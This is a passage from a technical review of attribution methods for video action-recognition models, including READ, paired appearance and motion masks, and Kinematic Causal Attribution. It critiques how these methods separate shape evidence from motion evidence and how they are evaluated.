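The person test used only the videos with hand-drawn boxes. STEP did best on deletion and worst on insertion. Uchiyama and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the maps, because deletion favours maps that pick out the most critical pixels, however scattered, while insertion favours connected regions. STEP is slow because it needs many rounds of gradient calculation for every clip.

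The optical flow in this method is used only to place the box. A box that covers a skateboard from start to finish removes both its shape and its movement, so a drop in the score could come from losing either. The box may also leave some motion evidence behind, because a blank square moving along the skateboard's path still shows that path. A network that relied on the path might keep much of its score.

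REVEX, which also removes parts of the input, has the same ambiguity whenever a removed part carries both shape and movement.

### Measuring links between frames

Relevance propagation can also show how much of the surrounding video a model uses for a prediction. *Temporal Relevance Analysis for Video Action Models* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied convolutional networks that make a prediction for each frame and average them. It propagated the relevance of each frame's prediction back to every input frame, after cancelling relevance that supported other classes equally. This gives a grid in which row i holds the relevance of every input frame to frame i's prediction. The range of frame i is the shortest run of frames around it that holds 97.5% of the relevance in its row.

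For a 16-frame I3D, the range averaged 6.6 frames on Kinetics-400 and 8.2 on Something-Something. To check this, Fan and colleagues gave the model only a window of frames for each prediction and filled the rest of the clip with copies of the window's first and last frames. Accuracy levelled off at a window of about 8 frames on Kinetics and 10 on Something-Something, roughly in line with the relevance scores.

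Across 15 models, range had almost no correlation with accuracy. Widening the kernels of one 16-frame network from three frames to seven increased its range from 8.0 to 13.4 frames, but accuracy fell slightly, from 68.6% to 68.1%. The range also hardly changed with the action. Most Something-Something classes fell between 7.7 and 8.2 frames, and the classes that people had judged to depend on time had ranges similar to the rest.

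Links between frames capture motion better than a score for each frame does, but they don't prove that a model uses motion. Model C links its two frames without responding to movement, and a network might likewise use neighbouring frames only to get a clearer view of an object.

### Scores from a single run

Running the model repeatedly is too slow for live video, so newer methods get the scores from calculations the model already makes. For transformers, *STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024) derives a map over space and time from attention values in one forward pass. The reported time is 0.16 seconds per clip, compared with minutes for methods that rerun the model.

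Their baselines were weak in places. One gave Shapley scores to eight segments of the clip, so it had no spatial detail. The other, LIME, covered parts of single frames and measured the effect on a separate image transformer, so it explained a different model. Trędowicz and colleagues also repeat a general concern that attention weights show how tokens mix but do not necessarily explain the prediction faithfully.

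The most thorough recent work concerns state-space models, which read a video as one long sequence and carry information forward in a running state. VideoMamba, for example, turns a 16-frame clip into 3,136 patches plus one token for the class. At each step, the model shrinks the old state and adds something from the new token. In simplified form,

$$h_s = a_s h_{s-1} + b_s u_s$$

where $u_s$ is the input at step s, $a_s$ says how much of the old state survives and $b_s$ how much of the input enters. READ (October 2026) works this rule backwards from the state that the classifier reads at step S:

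$$h_S = \sum_{s} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{S} a_r\Big)\, b_s u_s$$

Each term is one token's share of the final state. Suppose the inputs are 4, 2 and 1, half the state survives each step, and each input is added in full. The final state is then 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ + 1 = 3, and each token contributes 1. In VideoMamba, the values of a and b depend on the clip, but the forward pass has already computed them, so the split is exact.

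READ then converts shares of the state into shares of the class score. In each of the model's layers, it measures how far each token's contribution pushes towards the class. It also returns credit to patches that a small convolution had blended together, and lowers the score of tokens whose effects in different layers cancel. Adding up the layers gives one signed score per patch, and these scores form the spatial map. Averaging the scores within each frame, and correcting for frames that reach the classifier more easily because of their position in the sequence, gives a time profile. The sum over layers is an approximation because it ignores how later layers transform the output of earlier ones.

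Trędowicz and colleagues measured faithfulness as insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, so higher is better. These are the results for the middle-sized VideoMamba on Something-Something (SS), Kinetics-400 (K) and COIN, a collection of instructional videos. MambaLRP adapts relevance propagation to state-space models.

| Method | Ranking frames: SS / K / COIN | Ranking patches across the clip: SS / K / COIN |
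|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 / −0.02 / −0.02 | −0.03 / −0.03 / −0.03 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.30 / 0.26 / 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.08 / 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.25 / 0.27 |
| MambaLRP | 0.18 / 0.14 / 0.25 | 0.47 / 0.55 / 0.61 |
| READ | 0.15 / 0.14 / 0.30 | 0.39 / 0.45 / 0.55 |

READ had a clear lead only in ranking COIN's frames. MambaLRP was better at ranking patches on all three datasets at every model size.

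COIN also records when each step of a procedure starts and ends. READ's highest-scoring frame fell inside the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on the model size. With random scores, the figure was 44% to 52%, because the steps fill about half of the sampled frames. READ was the best of the methods tested on this measure, but its margin was too small for a user to rely on it for a single clip. In space, its highest-scoring point landed on a hand or object in 81% of annotated Something-Something frames, compared with 90% for MambaLRP and 70% for always choosing the centre of the picture.

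READ's main advantage is its low memory use. On the largest VideoMamba, a slower version of READ needed only 0.06 gigabytes beyond what classification used, compared with 7 for a fast version of MambaLRP. The slower version took 209 milliseconds. Classification with a map from the faster version took 162 milliseconds, compared with 37 for classification alone, 180 for the fast MambaLRP and about two seconds for integrated gradients.

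READ's time profile measures temporal importance, not motion, because once a and b are fixed, the final state is a plain sum over tokens, which cannot detect a step to the right. If VideoMamba is sensitive to movement, that must come from elsewhere, such as how a and b change with the clip or how one layer builds on another. READ holds a and b constant and only approximates the interaction between layers.

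One of the paper's experiments raises a related doubt. Each layer also has a gate that scales the scan's output. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the model with another clip's gate values, and the model predicted the other clip's class in about 90% of 80 pairs. When they used the other clip's scan settings instead, this happened in at most 2% of pairs. They see this as support for READ, which treats the gate as fixed. It could equally count against the map, because READ divides credit among tokens that pass through the scan, while the gate determines the class.

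### Important because visible

A frame can matter because it is the only one that shows what identifies the action. In Price and Damen's study, the late frames scored highest for "plugging something into something". The dataset has a similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again, so the end of the clip distinguishes the two. A still image of the plug resting in its socket would be enough to distinguish them.

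The KTH running clip has the same problem. Both networks' masks fell on the frames in which the runner is in view. Freezing replaces those frames with copies of the frame before them. If that earlier frame shows an empty field, freezing removes the runner as well as the motion, and a network that recognises runners by their shape would fail too. The drop in I3D's score from 0.993 to 0.208 under freezing is therefore not clear evidence that it uses motion. Reversing the masked frames kept the runner in view, and I3D's score was 0.999.

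Freezing is therefore a fair test of motion only if the repeated frame shows the object. When it does, freezing has an advantage over the alternatives because it stops the movement but keeps the detail. Deleting or covering a region removes both shape and movement. Blurring can remove fine detail while leaving the movement of a large body visible.

The two-dot clip shows the difference. The table adds a fourth model, D, which scores a step of one pixel in either direction:

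| Model | Frame 2 blank | Frame 1 repeated | Frames in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a dot in either frame | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B: a step to the right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: a dot in both frames | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: a step in either direction | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four models output 1 on the original clip, and each frame's Shapley value is 0.5 for every model when blank frames replace the removed ones. Blanking a frame lowers all four outputs, but repeating the first frame lowers only those of B and D, the two models that respond to movement.

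Reversal has the advantage of keeping every frame, so no single picture looks strange. It tests whether order matters, but it fails to detect Model D's reliance on movement, because that model's output doesn't depend on the movement's direction. Many real actions, such as clapping, look much the same forwards and backwards, which explains why reversing a clap left I3D's score at 0.999 while freezing it cut the score to 0.026.

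A drop in the model's score when a clip is reversed does not always mean that the model followed a movement. A network could score early frames for an open door and late frames for a closed one, then add the two scores. Reversing the clip would lower the total, even though the network never compared one frame with the next.

For the same clapping clip, the convolutional LSTM scored 0.996 on the original, 0.997 with the masked frames frozen and 0.996 with them reversed. The mask covered at least one full clap. The network may have recognised the pose, or it may have detected the movement in frames outside the mask. Freezing the whole clip on a frame with the hands in view would help show which.

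## Separate masks for where and when

A single space-time mask cannot separate shape from movement. In November 2026, Vasu and colleagues proposed fitting two masks to each clip. The appearance mask marks the pixels that stay sharp while the rest are blurred. The motion mask marks the frames to keep, and a copy of the nearest kept frame replaces each of the others. For a classifier that recognises "put-down plate", the appearance mask is meant to mark the plate, and the motion mask is meant to mark the frames in which it is lowered.

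### Blurring pixels and copying frames

The method takes eight evenly spaced frames from the clip and leaves the classifier unchanged. Write $x_i$ for frame i, $\tilde x_i$ for a heavily blurred copy of it, and $M_{a,i}$ for that frame's appearance mask, which has a value from 0 to 1 at every pixel. The first edit is

$$x_i^{\text{app}} = M_{a,i}\odot x_i + (1-M_{a,i})\odot \tilde x_i$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The motion mask has one number per frame, $m_i$. The second edit works on the frames that have already been through the first:

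$$\hat x_i = \begin{cases} x_i^{\text{app}} & \text{if } m_i > 0.5\\ x_{j^*(i)}^{\text{app}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $j^*(i)$ is the kept frame nearest to frame i.

In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels a kitchen clip "pour water". With the frames numbered 0 to 7, the motion mask keeps frames 3 and 6, in which a hand operates the tap above a pot. It drops frame 0, which shows the whole sink, and frame 7, in which the camera turns away. Under the copying rule, the classifier receives frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, so the only movement left is one jump between two pictures. The appearance mask covers the tap, the pot and the hand. STEP and extremal perturbation, the single-mask methods used for comparison, mark different regions in nearly every frame, including those that show the sink and the turning camera.

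Choosing which frame to copy is an all-or-nothing step, so a gradient-based search can't optimize it directly. The search therefore uses a common workaround, the straight-through estimator. The classifier always receives an exact copy of one frame, but the search calculates the gradient as if the classifier had received a weighted blend of the candidates, with weights that favour nearby frames. This approximation is most accurate when one candidate clearly has the highest weight or when the candidates look alike.

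Every mask value starts at 0.27, below the cut-off of 0.5. Over 500 steps, the search moves the values towards 0 or 1. A frame is dropped unless the search raises its value.

### The loss terms

For a classifier with separate outputs for the noun and the verb, the search minimises, in outline,

$$L_{\text{noun}} + L_{\text{verb}} + \lambda_A L_{\text{area}}(M_a) + \lambda_M L_{\text{area}}(M_m) + \lambda_S L_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_D L_{\text{sep}}$$

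The first two terms fall as the classifier becomes more confident in the noun and the verb. The noun term is meant to shape the appearance mask, and the verb term the motion mask. But both terms depend on the same edited clip, so each can also change the other's mask.

The area terms limit how much each mask may keep. They use STEP's comparison of the sorted mask values with a list of ones and zeros, but penalise only values above the list:

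$$L_{\text{area}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\max(0,\; m_{(i)} - t_i)\big]^2$$

Here $m_{(i)}$ is the i-th largest mask value and $t_i$ is the i-th entry in the list. With a budget of four frames out of eight, the list is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. A mask that keeps five frames gets a penalty of 1/8, and one that keeps two gets none. Penalising differences in both directions would give the two-frame mask a penalty of 2/8 and push it to add unneeded frames.

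The smoothness term favours solid patches over scattered pixels. The separation term, $L_{\text{sep}}$, discourages the appearance mask from marking pixels in frames that the motion mask drops. Those pixels never reach the classifier because a copy of another frame replaces them.

Something-Something V2 has a single label for each action, so it has no separate noun and verb to guide each mask. For classifiers with one output, Vasu and colleagues add a term that pulls the motion mask towards frames with more optical flow. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias towards parts of the clip with a lot of movement.

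They measured the bias on 50 Something-Something clips. The correlation between the motion mask and the amount of flow in each frame was 0.37 with the flow term and −0.21 without it, so the other terms alone tended to favour frames with slightly less movement. The flow term also raised the share of frames kept from 38% to 67%. If the mask favours frames with more movement on this dataset, the cause may therefore be the flow term rather than the classifier.

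### Testing each mask separately

The usual insertion and deletion tests rank every voxel in one list. Vasu and colleagues test the two masks separately. The appearance test keeps the frames dropped by the motion mask frozen, sharpens or blurs pixels in the order given by the appearance mask, and measures the model's confidence in the noun. The motion test starts from the clip as blurred by the appearance mask, unfreezes or freezes whole frames, and measures confidence in the verb. For a classifier with one output, both tests measure confidence in the class.

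The two axes use different replacements, and Sarpong and Commey note that both kinds of curve depend on the replacement chosen. Comparing an appearance AUC of 0.10 with a motion AUC of 0.21 therefore does not show which kind of evidence mattered more.

The experiments used 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 400 from EGTEA Gaze+, both filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, and 200 from Something-Something V2. The classifiers were TimeSformer, a video transformer, and TSM, a convolutional network. TSM processes frames separately but shifts some of each frame's features to other frames, so later layers can relate them. The single-mask methods had no motion mask, so Vasu and colleagues added one to each. These are the results for TSM:

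| Dataset and method | Deletion AUC, appearance / motion (lower is better) | Insertion AUC, appearance / motion (higher is better) | Pixels / frames kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC: extremal perturbation | 0.15 / 0.50 | 0.40 / 0.53 | 50.0 / 61.5 |
| EPIC: STEP | 0.20 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.70 | 70.2 / 89.8 |
| EPIC: paired masks | 0.10 / 0.21 | 0.44 / 0.66 | 10.3 / 24.5 |
| EGTEA: extremal perturbation | 0.41 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.79 | 50.5 / 61.6 |
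| EGTEA: STEP | 0.46 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 60.6 / 81.8 |
| EGTEA: paired masks | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 12.4 / 37.9 |
| Something-Something: extremal perturbation | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.26 / 0.40 | 52.0 / 64.4 |
| Something-Something: STEP | 0.15 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 79.3 / 86.7 |
| Something-Something: paired masks | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 22.8 / 22.1 |

The paired masks are much smaller than the others and have the lowest motion deletion AUC on all three datasets. With TimeSformer, they have the lowest deletion AUC on both axes for every dataset. Computing a map takes 11.7 seconds per kitchen clip on TSM, about the same as STEP.

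The kept frames were also enough to preserve TSM's original answer on 98% of EPIC-Kitchens clips and 99% of EGTEA clips. On EPIC-Kitchens, they amounted to an average of about two distinct pictures out of eight. STEP's motion mask kept nearly all the frames on that dataset but preserved only 65% of answers.

On Something-Something, the kept frames preserved only 13% of answers, so the mask usually left out evidence the classifier needed. Two frames may be too few for classes that depend on how something moves. STEP preserved 93% of answers, but it kept 87% of the frames.

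The flow experiment gives another reason to doubt the results on Something-Something. It used the same flow weight as the main results, but on its 50 clips the masks kept 67% of the frames and preserved 47% of the answers. The results on this dataset therefore seem to depend heavily on which clips were used or on some other difference between the runs.

### Small masks and low scores

The paired masks often lose on insertion. Vasu and colleagues reply that insertion favours large masks. A mask pushed towards 0 or 1 does not rank the pixels outside it. Once the test has restored a small mask's pixels, the rest return in arbitrary order, while a larger mask can go on restoring useful ones. Suppose that two masks keep shares $a_1 < a_2$ of the clip, and that confidence stops rising after $a_1$ for the small mask but keeps rising with a slope of at least σ for the large one. The gap between their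 insertion AUCs is then at least the area of a triangle:

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)^2$$

This proof assumes that nothing outside a mask helps until the whole clip is restored, which is rarely true of real masks. In a separate experiment that did not need this assumption, Vasu and colleagues built artificial masks in which half the marked positions came from a gradient ranking and half were random. Growing these masks from 5% to 60% of the clip raised insertion AUC from 0.303 to 0.444, while deletion AUC fell only from 0.252 to 0.224. Mask size affects insertion more than deletion, so deletion is a reasonable main measure for comparing masks of very different sizes.

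But Vasu and colleagues conclude that a low deletion AUC alone is not evidence of a good explanation. When they made the separation term very weak on Something-Something, motion deletion AUC fell to an apparently excellent 0.03, even though the motion mask had collapsed and the frames it kept preserved only 4% of answers. The main Something-Something results, with low deletion, low insertion and few answers preserved, look like a milder version of the same failure.

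The motion test also gives the paired masks an advantage, because it starts from each method's own blurred clip. In the "pour water" example, only three frames contain sharp pixels, and the motion mask keeps two of them. The deletion test freezes those two first, replacing them with frames that are mostly or entirely blurred. The tap and the pot nearly disappear, so confidence should fall whether or not the classifier uses motion. STEP and extremal perturbation leave sharp regions in nearly every frame, so freezing a frame usually leaves the objects visible.

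Part of the gap between 0.21 and 0.50 on EPIC-Kitchens therefore probably comes from the appearance masks. An experiment on EGTEA fits this explanation. Adding the separation term, which clears the appearance mask from dropped frames, cut motion deletion AUC from 0.48 to 0.08. Running the motion test on unblurred clips would remove the advantage.

The paper's conclusion also overstates one result. According to the conclusion, the paired masks have the highest complementary fidelity on both axes, meaning that removing what they mark changes the classifier's answer most often. This is correct on the motion axis with TSM, but on the appearance axis, STEP with an added motion mask scored higher on all three datasets (0.87 versus 0.44 on EPIC-Kitchens).

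### Verbs are not pure motion

Using the verb to guide the motion mask assumes the verb output depends mainly on movement. Price and Damen (2019), in *An Evaluation of Action Recognition Models on EPIC-Kitchens*, compared TSM with TSN, which scores frames separately and averages the results. In kitchens seen during training, TSN identified 49.7% of verbs and TSM 57.9%, while for nouns they scored 39.9% and 40.8%. *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020) reports a similar gain of 6.4 to 8 points in verb accuracy from models that relate frames over time.

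Comparing frames helps more with verbs than with nouns, but a network that cannot do this still gets about half the verbs right. Some of these may be guesses at common verbs, since three verbs account for 53% of the training actions. In unfamiliar kitchens, TSM identified 43.5% of verbs from colour frames and 52.7% from optical flow, so the colour version was apparently missing some useful motion evidence.

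A classifier can also guess the verb from the object, since a drawer, for example, is usually there to be opened or closed. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, tested this by holding some verb–object pairs out of training. On kitchen videos, the verb accuracy of a leading method fell from 65.5% on familiar pairs to 49.6% on new ones, although it had seen each verb and each object in training. The method's verb features for a clip and for the same clip in reverse had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Some similarity is natural because both clips contain the same frames, but the features should distinguish opening a drawer from closing it more clearly than that.

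Even people use more than hand movement to identify verbs. In *Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Capture Both Hand- and Object-Centric Cues?*, Tateno, Stergiou and colleagues (2026) showed 18 people kitchen clips with the object's name and ten possible verbs. Accuracy was 73.6% on unedited clips, 70.5% with the hands digitally removed and 63.9% with the object removed. These results show that much of the evidence for a verb can lie in what happens to the object, but they do not separate motion from appearance, because clips without hands still show the object moving.

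A motion mask guided by the verb therefore finds the frames that affect the verb output, whether or not they do so through motion. If TSM recognises "open" from the sight of a drawer, the mask may keep the frame that shows the drawer most clearly.

### When, but not where

The motion mask has one value per frame, so it cannot show where in the frame the movement occurs. In the "pour water" clip, the hand, the water and the camera may all move between frames 3 and 6, and the mask cannot separate them. The appearance mask cannot reliably identify the important movement either, because a region can matter for its shape while that movement happens elsewhere. Neither mask names the movement, which concept-based methods such as DANCE try to do.

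Copying frames gives the method an advantage over a single blurred mask, because it can distinguish Models B and C where STEP cannot. In the two-dot clip, the motion mask can drop a frame for Model C, which needs a dot in each frame, but must keep both frames for Model B, which detects a step to the right.

However, as with subtraction, a model may need several frames without using motion. For example, if a clip shows a knife only at the start and a sliced onion only at the end, dropping either frame removes an object as well as a change.

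The choice of frame can matter too. When Huang and colleagues tested C3D on single-frame clips from Kinetics, choosing the frame on which the model was most confident raised accuracy by about 4 points. In ice-skating clips, for example, this avoided frames of an empty rink. A drop in confidence after freezing can therefore simply mean that the remaining frame shows the action poorly.

If one kept frame preserves the answer, the classifier did not need that clip's movement to reach it. A mask that keeps five frames is harder to interpret, because the reason could be movement, several objects or several poses. The area term also does not penalize a mask that is already within its budget, so some of the kept frames may be unnecessary.

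### Leaks between the masks

To test whether the noun and verb guide separate masks, Vasu and colleagues measured gradients at the end of the search on 200 EGTEA clips. For each mask, they divided the influence of the unintended output by that of the intended one, so a ratio of zero would mean the unintended output had no influence. The median ratio for the appearance mask was 0.85, meaning the verb influenced it almost as strongly as the noun did. For the motion mask, the median was 1.23, so in a typical clip the noun influenced it more than the verb did.

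The mean ratio for the motion mask was even higher, at 5.31, because the verb gradient in the denominator was close to zero for some clips. Vasu and colleagues consider the median more representative. They accept that these results do not support a claim of clean separation and suggest blocking the unintended gradients in future versions.

They also tested whether separate noun and verb guidance matters at all. On 50 EGTEA clips, they replaced the two losses with a single blended one and kept everything else:

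| | Separate noun and verb losses | One blended loss |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance deletion AUC | 0.128 | 0.152 |
| Motion deletion AUC | 0.234 | 0.285 |
| Appearance insertion AUC | 0.630 | 0.673 |
| Motion insertion AUC | 0.703 | 0.778 |
| Frames kept | about 27% | 36.3% |

Separate losses improved deletion and made the motion mask smaller, but worsened insertion. Vasu and colleagues conclude that the noun and verb contribute substantially to the separation, but the effect on motion deletion is about 0.05. The paired masks beat the single-mask methods by more than 0.5 on the full EGTEA sample, so most of that advantage must come from other parts of the method or from how the test works.

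Another experiment used the same procedure with a single space-time mask. Its appearance deletion AUC was 0.43 on EGTEA and 0.22 on EPIC-Kitchens, compared with 0.27 and 0.10 for the paired masks. This supports using two masks to locate important regions, but it does not show that one mask contains motion evidence and the other appearance evidence. Vasu and colleagues similarly note that the method separates the edits but cannot force the classifier to separate the two kinds of evidence internally.

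### The "wash" audit

The most practical use of the motion mask may be to find actions that a classifier recognises without their movement. Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 EGTEA clips by TSM's predicted verb and looked for verbs with high confidence and few kept frames. These came out on top:

| Predicted verb | Clips | Average frames kept, out of 8 | Average verb confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash | 5 | 0.8 | 90% |
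| Cut | 10 | 1.4 | 85% |
| Move around | 4 | 1.5 | 78% |
| Close | 3 | 1.7 | 88% |

Washing involves movement, yet the mask kept less than one frame on average. Vasu and colleagues suggest that TSM may recognise "wash" from the sink or the running water, though the mask alone cannot establish this.

Five clips is a very small sample. An average of 0.8 kept frames means that the mask kept none in at least one clip, so the copying rule had no frame to copy there. Since every frame starts below the cut-off, an empty mask could mean that the classifier needs no movement or that the gradient was too small for the search to keep any frame. The collapsed masks on Something-Something show that a nearly empty mask can be the result of a failed search.

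Some of the evidence favours the shortcut explanation. A mask that keeps only one frame freezes the clip, and the kept frames preserved 99% of TSM's answers across the 400 EGTEA clips in the main test. If the "wash" clips behaved like the rest, TSM gave the same answer with little or no movement in the input.

Vasu and colleagues proposed two direct tests but did not run them. The first would freeze the whole clip on the frame with the strongest appearance evidence. Confidence in "wash" should stay high if TSM relies on the sink and fall if it relies on the scrubbing. The second would keep the appearance but change the path of the movement, to see whether TSM responds to movement at all.

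## Freezing a part's motion while keeping its shape

To find out which moving part of a clip mattered, a researcher has to freeze one part while the rest keep moving. Wang does this with Kinematic Causal Attribution (KCA), an October 2026 method for videos made of 3D points instead of pixels.

These videos come from depth sensors, which measure the distance to each surface in view. Each frame is a cloud of points with three coordinates each and no colour, so shape, which Wang calls geometry, is the only appearance evidence. The sensor samples the surfaces afresh for each frame, so the 57th point in one frame has no connection to the 57th point in the next. *Point 4D Transformer Networks for Spatio-Temporal Modeling* (2021) notes that points can also drop out of view and that tracking methods usually rely on colour. That paper introduced P4Transformer, one of the three networks Wang studied.

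KCA therefore follows regions rather than single points. It uses k-means clustering to group nearby points in the first frame, normally into 12 regions. It then repeats the clustering in each later frame, starting from the previous frame's region centres. A region might cover a forearm or part of the torso.

### Four versions of one region

For each region, KCA runs the model on four versions of the clip. Everything outside the region stays the same.

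| Version | Shape | Motion | What happens to the region's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | kept | kept | Nothing |
| Frozen | kept | removed | Its first-frame points appear in every frame |
| Moving proxy | removed | kept | All its points collapse onto its centre, which moves as before |
| Static proxy | removed | removed | All its points collapse onto its first-frame centre and stay there |

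Write $\varphi$ for the class score on the unchanged clip and add a subscript for the other three. Frozen-clip subtraction stops the whole scene and subtracts one map from another, whereas KCA compares these four outputs directly. The effect of the region's motion appears twice, once with its real shape and once without it. The motion score is the average of the two effects, and the geometry score follows the same pattern:

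$$S_{\text{mot}} = \tfrac12\big[(\varphi-\varphi_{\text{frozen}}) + (\varphi_{\text{moving}}-\varphi_{\text{static}})\big]$$

$$S_{\text{geo}} = \tfrac12\big[(\varphi-\varphi_{\text{moving}}) + (\varphi_{\text{frozen}}-\varphi_{\text{static}})\big]$$

The two scores always add up to $\varphi-\varphi_{\text{static}}$, the region's total. The interaction measures how much more the motion matters when the shape is there:

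$$\Delta = \varphi-\varphi_{\text{frozen}}-\varphi_{\text{moving}}+\varphi_{\text{static}}$$

Take an invented model whose score for "wave" is 0.9 on the original clip, 0.3 with the forearm frozen, 0.4 with a moving proxy and 0.2 with a static one. Then

$$S_{\text{mot}}=\tfrac12(0.6+0.2)=0.4,\qquad S_{\text{geo}}=\tfrac12(0.5+0.1)=0.3$$

The total is 0.7 and the interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4.

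If we remove the motion first, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so motion gets credit for 0.6. If we remove the shape first, removing the motion then lowers the score from 0.4 to 0.2, so motion gets credit for only 0.2. There is no good reason to prefer either order, so KCA averages the two credits. This average is motion's Shapley value in a game with two players, motion and shape.

The order of removal matters on real clips. With 12 regions on P4Transformer, the interaction averaged 0.63 times the size of the region's total. Always removing motion first would have raised motion's share of the importance on moving body parts from 73% to 88%.

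### What counts as motion

In the two-dot clip, the region is the dot, which is a single pixel. It has no shape to lose, so the moving proxy is the dot itself. Model B, which detects a step to the right, outputs 1 for the unchanged clip and the moving proxy, and 0 for the other two versions. Its motion score is therefore 1 and its geometry score is 0, as they should be.

Model A checks only whether a dot is present, so it outputs 1 for all four versions and both its scores are 0. KCA never removes the dot, so its scores don't measure the effect of the dot's presence.

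Wang chose the static proxy because deletion can make a model that ignores movement appear to use it. If the fourth version deleted the dot, Model A's output would fall to 0 in that version, and the formulas would give ½ to motion and ½ to geometry, even though Model A ignores movement. In a controlled experiment with artificial clips, a model that could use only shape appeared to be 49% motion-driven with deletion and 0% with the static proxy.

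Freezing a part removes its later poses along with the movement between them, and the proxy does not fix this. For example, a model that outputs 1 if the dot appears at pixel 3 in any frame needs only a single frame to detect it. Yet freezing the dot at pixel 2 lowers the model's output to 0, and KCA gives it a motion score of 1. KCA would also credit motion to a network that recognises a raised arm if the clip began with the arm hanging down.

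Repeating the analysis with a different frozen frame can help. If we freeze the dot where it is in frame 2, the pixel 3 model outputs 1 throughout and its motion score drops to 0, while Model B keeps its score of 1. When Wang froze P4Transformer's regions at the middle frame, the average motion share on moving body parts fell from 0.73 to 0.68. This change is small, but an average over 40 clips could hide larger changes in individual clips.

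### When several regions carry the same evidence

Testing one region at a time takes 37 runs of the model for 12 regions. It can also miss important evidence. If an arm spans three regions, freezing one leaves two moving, and the model's answer may stay the same each time, making all three regions look unimportant.

KCA has a second estimator for such cases. It makes 256 versions of the clip, and in each one it decides at random, for every region, whether to keep the motion and whether to keep the shape. It then fits

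$$\varphi \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{\text{regions}} \big(\mu M + \gamma G + \iota MG\big)$$

where M and G are 1 if the version keeps that region's motion or geometry and 0 if not. The motion score is μ + ι/2 and the geometry score is γ + ι/2. In the forearm example, μ is 0.2, γ is 0.1 and ι is 0.4, which gives 0.4 and 0.3 again. With many regions the answers can differ, because the fit averages each region's effect over many combinations of the others.

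On an A100 GPU, the one-region-at-a-time version takes about 0.5 seconds per clip, and the averaged version takes 2.3 seconds. Both need only the model's outputs, so they work on models whose internals are hidden.

### One arm, two tasks

Checking the split between motion and geometry requires models whose evidence is known. Wang began with artificial clips of three point clusters, where the class was the position of the odd cluster. In one task the odd cluster moved, and in the other it was larger and nothing moved. Motion's share of the odd cluster's importance was 1.00 in the moving task and 0.00 in the size task.

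The harder test used MSR-Action3D, a set of 567 depth videos in which ten people perform 20 actions. Wang kept the videos in which the right arm did at least 30% of the moving, 163 for training and 200 for testing, and built two tasks from them:

- In the speed task, one class has the original arm and the other has the same arm replayed at a quarter of its speed.
- In the thickness task, one class has the original arm and the other has an arm three times as thick, moving as before.

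A separate model was trained on each task. KCA then scored 40 test clips per task, taken from the normal-speed class in one and the thick-arm class in the other, so that KCA could always remove the cue. The motion share is the sum of the arm's positive motion scores divided by the sum of its positive motion and geometry scores.

Wang repeated this with three kinds of network. P4Transformer uses attention and PSTNet uses convolutions. *Mamba4D* (2025) introduced the third, a state-space model meant to avoid the high cost of attention on long videos. The brackets hold 95% intervals:

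| Network | Accuracy, speed / thickness | Motion share, speed task | Motion share, thickness task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4Transformer | 80.5% / 83.5% | 0.83 (0.77–0.88) | 0.60 (0.53–0.67) |
| PSTNet | 80.5% / 90.2% | 0.86 (0.82–0.89) | 0.30 (0.21–0.37) |
| Mamba4D | 77.5% / 89.2% | 0.92 (0.89–0.95) | 0.61 (0.52–0.69) |

The motion share was higher in the speed task on all three networks. A map of movement computed without any model put 28% of its weight on the arm in both tasks, so the difference did not come from the arm moving more in one set of clips. Smaller versions of the networks, trained on a laptop, gave the same ordering. For P4Transformer, the share was 0.81 in the speed task and 0.39 in the other task.

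*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* had used a similar design on still images, training one network to name a digit and another to name a shape in the same pictures. A correct map in that test showed where in the image the evidence was. Wang's audit uses the same arm both times, so the map must show the kind of evidence.

A model that used only thickness should have a motion share near 0, but the P4Transformer and Mamba4D thickness models both had a share of about 0.6. Wang gives two reasons, which the audit does not separate. Freezing the arm changes its pose in most frames, which can affect a shape detector, and the models may also respond to movement that does not help them with the task.

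The speed task may not test speed alone either. If the slowed arm fills a clip of the same length, it completes only about a quarter of its movement and never reaches some of the later poses. A model could then tell the classes apart by whether the arm reaches a certain height.

### Six training runs

Wang trained the P4Transformer pair six times with different random starting weights. In three runs the speed model stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance with two classes:

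| Run | Accuracy, speed / thickness | Motion share, speed / thickness | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% / 83.5% | 0.83 / 0.60 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| 2 | 67.8% / 88.8% | 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| 3 | 78.8% / 77.5% | 0.85 / 0.78 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| 1 (speed model at chance) | 50.0% / 86.5% | 0.65 / 0.55 | −0.02 to 0.21 |
| 4 (speed model at chance) | 50.0% / 72.2% | 0.60 / 0.81 | −0.32 to −0.08 |
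| 5 (speed model at chance) | 50.0% / 80.5% | 0.73 / 0.69 | −0.05 to 0.17 |

The gap had the right sign in all three usable runs, and its interval excluded zero in two of them. That is decent support, but the main comparison uses run 0, which has the largest gap of the six. The intervals also account only for the choice of clips, not for randomness in training.

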